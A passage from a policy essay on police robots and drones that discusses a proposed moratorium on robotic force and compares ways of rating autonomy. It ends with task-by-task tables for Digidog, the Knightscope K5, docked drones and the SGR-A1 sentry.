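None of these parts mentions autonomy, so the moratorium would apply equally to Dallas, AnBot, machine A and machine B, and nobody would have to decide whether a drone that steers itself is semi-autonomous. The ban on uses likely to cause injury also covers improvised uses and equipment that sellers don't call a weapon. Isaacs and colleagues mention a drone payload, marketed as a "sound distraction system", that fires five bursts at 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun shot. That is about 18 times the sound pressure of the shot and could damage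 someone's hearing. A separate rule would bar robots from deliberately touching people or blocking their way, except to rescue them or keep them away from hazards, so the moratorium's supporters recognise that a robot can cause harm without firing a weapon.

The Policing Project's two reasons for the moratorium are that weak oversight and the legal protections that shield police from liability make robotic force too risky at present, and that researchers know too little about how it affects people. The moratorium could end after a task force studies the products, sets criteria for safety and accuracy, consults the public, and proposes legal changes, including an end to immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that leads to injuries.

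Opponents of a ban argue that police might need an armed robot in an emergency such as a mass shooting, and that a ban would remove that option. The Policing Project replies that unregulated attempts to use one could also remove it, because one disaster might turn the public against police robots in general, including those for search and rescue. There is some support for this in San Francisco, which approved a police proposal for force-equipped robots in 2022 and then revoked its approval after a public backlash.

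The stronger objection to the moratorium concerns less lethal weapons. If a robot with a Taser would sometimes replace an officer with a gun, every year of the moratorium leads to deaths that could have been avoided, even if nobody can count them. The strength of this objection depends on whether remote force actually replaces worse force.

### Whether remote force spares people

In theory, there is a fairly strong case that remote operation reduces the use of lethal force. Officers who fear for their lives may shoot too early, and a remote operator has no such fear. Isaacs and colleagues add that an operator can hold fire in an ambiguous situation, which gives negotiators more time. A Taser works only at fairly close range, so officers facing an armed person often can't use one, but a robot could carry it closer without endangering them. Robots can sometimes also end a stand-off without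 using a weapon. In 2016, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used one to take a gun from a man who had barricaded himself.

The case against remote operation is that distance may make force easier to use. A suspect seen on a screen may seem less human, and Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared his work to a video game. When several officers watch the same feed, each may feel less responsible for the decision, though a group might also restrain its most aggressive member. Better technology doesn't clearly help, since Sinclair points out that more immersive equipment may make the operator less calm.

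There is little evidence on whether officers use more or less force when they act through a robot. According to the Policing Project, American police have not used lethal force through a robot since the 2016 Dallas case, so nobody can compare rates of force with and without robots. Departments could at least run simulations in which officers face the same scenarios in person and through a robot, and compare how often they shoot.

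Even if remote force does spare people, that mostly supports keeping officers at a distance, not self-navigation. A robot that an officer steers by remote control keeps the officer just as safe and allows just as much time to think. The Los Angeles and Dallas robots both kept officers at a distance without an autopilot.

The best argument for adding self-navigation is that it frees the operator's attention. An operator who doesn't have to steer around furniture can watch the suspect's hands, talk to him and listen to colleagues on the scene, which could improve the decision to use force. But the benefit lasts only if the department gives each operator one machine. Fresno's pilots can already fly several unarmed drones at once after training. If a department did the same with armed drones, the extra machines would take up the attention that self-navigation had freed.

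## Rating a police robot task by task

A machine that steers itself and a machine that aims itself can have the same average autonomy level, though their software can hurt people in different ways. Some engineers and lawyers have therefore given up the single level. They either rate a machine on several axes or, instead of rating it, list whether a person or the machine does each part of the work.

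### Where the robot works

A Knightscope K5 that drives itself around a fenced car park and one that drives itself through the Times Square subway station would get the same Sheridan–Verplank rating for movement because neither needs a person, even though the station is much harder to drive through. The ALFUS framework from NIST, the US standards institute, accounts for this difference. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) measures a machine on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans. Mission complexity includes how well the machine plans, works with others and keeps track of its situation.

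*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2004) reports that the ALFUS working group later formed a subcommittee of SAE. SAE, which grades automated driving on a single scale, has therefore also had experts who measure unmanned machines on three scales.

However, engineers using ALFUS still calculate a level from the measurements on all three axes, as Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*. The K5 could therefore get a higher level in the subway than in the car park with the same software and staff. This makes sense to an engineer assessing what the robot can do, but it could mislead a passenger who takes the higher level to mean that fewer people are supervising it. A police department could avoid this confusion by publishing the result for each axis separately.

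ALFUS also measures how difficult a job is, not how much harm it could do. Searching rubble for survivors is a complex mission in a complex environment, while firing a Taser at a man who stands still in an empty room is a simple mission in a simple environment. RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels* says ALFUS has drawbacks that prevent people from applying it directly. The page also describes a related method that predicts how autonomously a machine could perform instead of grading its past performance. This would suit a police buyer who hasn't used the robot yet, but the method is "non-contextual", so the buyer would still have to consider the robot's surroundings separately.

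### What people mean by autonomy

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), Kim, Anthis and Sebo reviewed 500 research papers. Of these, 238 used "autonomous" or a similar word only as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those, autonomy meant that no human operator was involved. The taxonomy divides robot autonomy into six forms. The police examples in the table are illustrations.

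| Form | What it measures | Police example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | A K5 makes its rounds without a pilot |
| Intentional | How far the robot works towards a goal it has a record of | A drone searches for a lost child instead of circling at random |
| Shared | How far the operator and the robot both work towards the goal | An officer steers Digidog while its software places the feet |
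| Non-deterministic | How much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified in advance | A Hangzhou robot composes directions for a tourist, but its traffic gestures are stored |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides and learns | Software decides which emergency call is most urgent |
| Physical | How freely the robot can move and how long it can run | A docked drone recharges itself between flights |

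Like Shneiderman, the Chicago researchers put the person's involvement and the machine's on separate axes, so both can be high. For example, both are high when a pilot supervises four drones that fly themselves.

The researchers concede that it is unclear how to measure non-deterministic autonomy. They consider counting the "if" statements in a robot's code, but that wouldn't work well for a language model. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a vocabulary than as a rating scale. The choice of words can matter on the street. The researchers cite an experiment in which people were less likely to swerve to avoid a robot they thought was autonomous than one they thought was under remote control. A pedestrian who wrongly believes a 300-pound patrol robot is autonomous might not step aside.

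*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) separates three meanings of autonomy that people tend to mix: the relationship between person and machine (in, on or out of the loop), the machine's complexity, and which decision it makes. These can vary independently. A toaster and a landmine are both simple machines with a human out of the loop once somebody has set them, but one decides when the bread is done and the other when to explode. In a police robot brochure, "AI-powered" refers to complexity, so a buyer still has to ask what the software decides and whether anyone can stop it.

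A drone programme may also include software that runs only in the control room. Mann's *The Robocop Continuum* classifies police technology on two axes, from hardware to software and from dependence on humans to autonomy. The bomb-disposal robot in Dallas was hardware that depended on humans, while a program that ranks emergency calls by itself would be autonomous software. Mann argues that the legal and ethical issues become more complex towards the autonomous software end. This is plausible, but less complex cases can still be severe, as the killing in Dallas showed. Her axes are most useful for making an inventory, because a policy that covers only robots could miss the software used to direct them.

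### Dividing the work

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The task force behind the report had reviewed many studies of autonomy levels and found that the levels focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when it can operate at several at once.

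The task force wasn't trying to slow automation down. It thought the military made too little use of automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points and automatic return after a lost signal, all of which have since become common in police drones. It proposed that designers look at a system in three ways:

- The first is by user, from the vehicle's operator to the team leader and the mission commander. In a police drone programme, software that picks which calls to answer changes the dispatcher's job more than the pilot's.
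- The second is by phase, since a drone may need a person's approval to launch but none to land.
- The third is by trade-off. The Predator, a military drone, collected so much more data that the number of analysts rose by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. A police department that counts only the pilots it saves could make the same mistake.

The task force also claimed that no system is fully autonomous, because people supervise every system to some degree. This holds only if supervision includes writing limits into the software beforehand, a standard by which even a landmine would count as supervised.

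Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, who were among the critics of the ten levels, developed a more detailed way to divide the work, called interdependence analysis. The designer breaks a job into small tasks and rates whether each member of the team, human or machine, could do each task reliably alone, unreliably alone, only with help, or not at all. The designer then asks whether the other members could make the work faster or more reliable, and whether their help is essential. The designer uses the answers to work out what each member needs to see of the others, predict about them and tell them to do.

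Suppose Digidog can climb a wet staircase by itself but sometimes slips. Its operator can't place its feet but can slow it down or choose another route, so the operator needs a view of the steps and a warning when the feet lose grip. Rating the robot's footing at level 8 wouldn't lead anyone to add that warning. The method takes a lot of work, however. It also describes what the robot and its operator can do, not what a department allows, so it is better suited to designing a robot than to regulating one.

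### Decisions reserved for people

The Policing Project proposes a rule that specifies which decisions people make, without assigning autonomy levels to robots. Human operators decide where a police robot travels or patrols and how it interacts with its surroundings and the public, and the system automatically logs their commands. Software may help choose a patrol area if a human is in the loop, and it may steer around obstacles and hazards without human approval.

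This would allow a K5 to patrol a car park that a person chose, and a drone to swerve around a wire. It would probably not allow a Hangzhou robot to warn a cyclist autonomously. A separate rule would reserve two-way conversation for human operators, who must give their name and agency, so the robots' language model could not give directions to tourists. General announcements are exempt, but a court would have to decide whether three spoken reminders to one cyclist count as an announcement or a conversation.

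The rule is easier to apply than a maximum level because anyone can ask who chose the car park. But its comment requires only "a reasonable degree of control", which the Policing Project acknowledges courts have probably not yet had a chance to define. A commander could accept the software's patrol map every morning without reading it. If the logs also recorded the software's suggestions, an auditor could count how often the commander changed one.

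Leaving obstacles to software also creates a gap. If a robot stops in a doorway because the floor is clear there, the rule seems to permit that as a navigation choice, even if it traps a frightened man inside. The Policing Project's separate ban on robots that deliberately block people's way might not apply, since nobody meant to block him.

### Six tasks and four questions

Several of these ideas fit into one table with a row for each of six tasks: navigation, detection, identification, choosing a response, force and fallback. The columns record who starts the task, what happens if the human does nothing, how long the human has to act and how many machines that person watches. The first column comes from those that later versions of the Sheridan–Verplank scale dropped, and the second separates level 5 from level 6. The last two determine whether someone on the loop could intervene in practice.

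"Not stated" means that the policies and news reports described so far don't give the answer, though a manufacturer or department may have given it elsewhere. "Secret" means that the answer belongs to a classified programme. A dash marks a question that doesn't apply.

For New York's Digidog, a tactical robot, most answers come from the police department's policy. The policy doesn't give the number of robots per operator, but an operator who keeps continuous control can hardly watch more than one.

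| Digidog | Who starts | If the human does nothing | Time the human has | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Operator | It should stay where it is | No limit | One |
| Detection | Operator, from live video | The video goes unexamined | While the object is in view | One |
| Identification | Operator, without facial recognition | The person or object stays unidentified | Depends on the incident | One |
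| Choice of response | Officers | Nothing happens | Depends on the incident | One |
| Force | Nobody, since the department doesn't arm it | – | – | – |
| Fallback | A fault, such as a lost signal | It may fall over | Not stated | One |

The patrol robot is the K5, as Knightscope advertised it.

| K5 | Who starts | If the human does nothing | Time the human has | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
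| Navigation | Robot, in an area people choose | It keeps patrolling | Not stated | Not stated |
| Detection | Robot | It sends the alert anyway | None before the alert | Not stated |
| Identification | Robot for number plates, a guard for most other things | The alert stays unexplained | Until the person leaves | Not stated |
| Choice of response | Guard or police officer | Nothing happens | Until the person leaves | Not stated |
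| Force | Nobody, since it only alerts people | – | – | – |
| Fallback | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Nine of the 21 questions that apply to the K5 are unanswered. Sending those nine to Knightscope would be more useful to a buyer than asking whether the robot is autonomous.

The drone as first responder is a typical docked, unarmed drone, like those in Cincinnati. "One or more" reflects the practice in Fresno, where trained pilots can fly several drones.

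| Docked drone | Who starts | If the human does nothing | Time the human has | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot, by approving the launch | It stays in its dock or, once launched, flies on to the address | No limit before launch, then the length of the flight | One or more |
| Detection | Pilot, sometimes with software that marks people or cars | The marks stay on the screen and the rest goes unnoticed | While the object is in view | One or more |
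| Identification | Pilot | Officers arrive without a description | Until officers arrive | One or more |
| Choice of response | Pilot and officers | Officers decide without the video | Until officers arrive | One or more |
| Force | Nobody | – | – | – |
| Fallback | Aircraft, when its battery runs low or the signal fails | It flies home or follows its lost-signal instructions | None once the signal has failed | One or more |

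The sentry is South Korea's SGR-A1.

| SGR-A1 | Who starts | If the human does nothing | Time the human has | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Nobody, since it stays in place | – | – | – |
| Detection | Gun | It keeps tracking the person | Secret | Secret |
| Identification | Gun, which by default treats anyone in the zone as an enemy | The person still counts as an enemy | Secret | Secret |
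| Choice of response | Gun, by asking for an access code | It still asks for the code | Secret | Secret |
| Force | Soldier, by Samsung's account | No shot, unless the gun has an automatic mode and it is on | Secret | Secret |
| Fallback | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |

Samsung and the American researchers disagree only about the force row of the sentry's table. A single overall level would make the whole machine's rating uncertain, even though nobody disputes that the gun detects people by itself.

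The tables also show that software often doesn't set the time limit. A program can set a 20-second veto period, but a guard who gets an alert from a K5 has until the intruder leaves, and a drone pilot has until officers reach the scene. Manuals don't list these limits, so a department has to measure them with each person watching as many machines as they would on a normal shift.

### Legislation, disagreement and updates

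A legislature can't easily vote on four tables of 24 cells each. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) offers lawmakers simpler draft definitions of three levels. In a non-autonomous system, a human plans both the robot's actions and its individual movements. In a low-autonomy system, the software plans the movements, such as a path around an obstacle, but chooses only among sequences of actions that people specified beforehand. A high-autonomy system works out its own sequence of actions to reach a goal.

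These definitions are clear, but they weren't written for police work. They exclude drones and cars, which the think tank expects lawmakers to regulate separately, and they probably also exclude a gun on a fixed mount. That leaves Digidog and the K5. The K5 resembles the think tank's example of a low-autonomy robot, a warehouse vehicle that steers around obstacles. Digidog would probably be low-autonomy too, because its software chooses its footing to suit the ground, even though an officer steers it and nobody steers the K5.

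A law could instead set limits on a few cells of the table. It might require that the robot use no force if the human does nothing, and forbid departments to deploy a robot whose fallback row is blank. Departments could publish the remaining answers without a legislative vote. Small departments would probably copy their answers from the manufacturer, which has an interest in making them look favorable. The Policing Project's proposals for independent testing, and for sellers to supply data that support their claims, would help with this.

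People who fill in the table may disagree. Scharre and Horowitz point out that no clear boundaries separate "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines, so people may give the same machine different labels. The table's questions are easier to settle, because a tester can send in a mock emergency call with no pilot at the controls and see whether the drone takes off. Some boundaries are still vague, so when a K5 reports a person in a restricted area, one rater may call that detection and another identification. They would still agree on the more important point, that the alert goes out without approval.

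Raters also need practice. Four researchers worked through 40 papers together to agree on the categories for the Chicago taxonomy before dividing up the other 460. A police department could ask an officer and an outsider to fill in the table separately and publish the cells where they differed.

Software updates are a more serious difficulty. The Foundation for American Innovation treats autonomy as a property of the software, since a new program can put the same robot at a different level. A robot's autonomy can also change during a single job. Reinmund and colleagues describe a disaster robot that an operator steers while the connection is good, but that does more of the work itself when the connection weakens. The table would therefore need a software version, a date and a separate copy for each mode. But updates also make a single overall level out of date, and the table at least shows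 which answer changed. If an update changed the K5's answer from "Nothing happens" to "It orders the person to leave", a resident could understand the change without knowing any scale.

### Autonomy limits that depend on contact

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, write about robots in hospitals, care homes and warehouses. They would give permission for one robot to do one kind of task at one site, so a robot permitted to patrol a car park would need separate permission for a subway station. To deal with updates, they would limit a robot's autonomy according to how its software learns and how closely it interacts with people.

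The scale runs from A0, where a person steers the robot, to A5, which has no defined way to qualify. A robot that physically helps people could reach at most A2, with live supervision, and one that takes part in clinical care at most A1. Software that stays fixed, or changes only through approved updates, could reach A4. Software that learns on site could reach A3, and software that learns from a whole fleet of robots only A2, unless each site approves the changes.

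A robot would earn its permission through supervised work. In one example at level A3, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. This is a weak test. If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs them at twice the permitted rate has about a 41% chance of passing after 400 hours, and one that needs them at four times the rate has about a 9% chance. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as untested proposals. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and their company, Wybe Labs, also wrote two of the scheme's three parts.

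Matching autonomy to contact suits police robots, but the care-home categories don't fit them. Those categories rank contact by how intimate it is, from none through conversation to physical help and clinical care. A care robot that helps someone out of a chair and a police robot that holds someone down may touch the same arm, but the person being held down hasn't agreed to it. A police version would also need to rank coercion, from giving an order to blocking a doorway to using a weapon. A robot would then be allowed less autonomy when giving an order than when giving directions, though a care-home scheme would count both as conversation.
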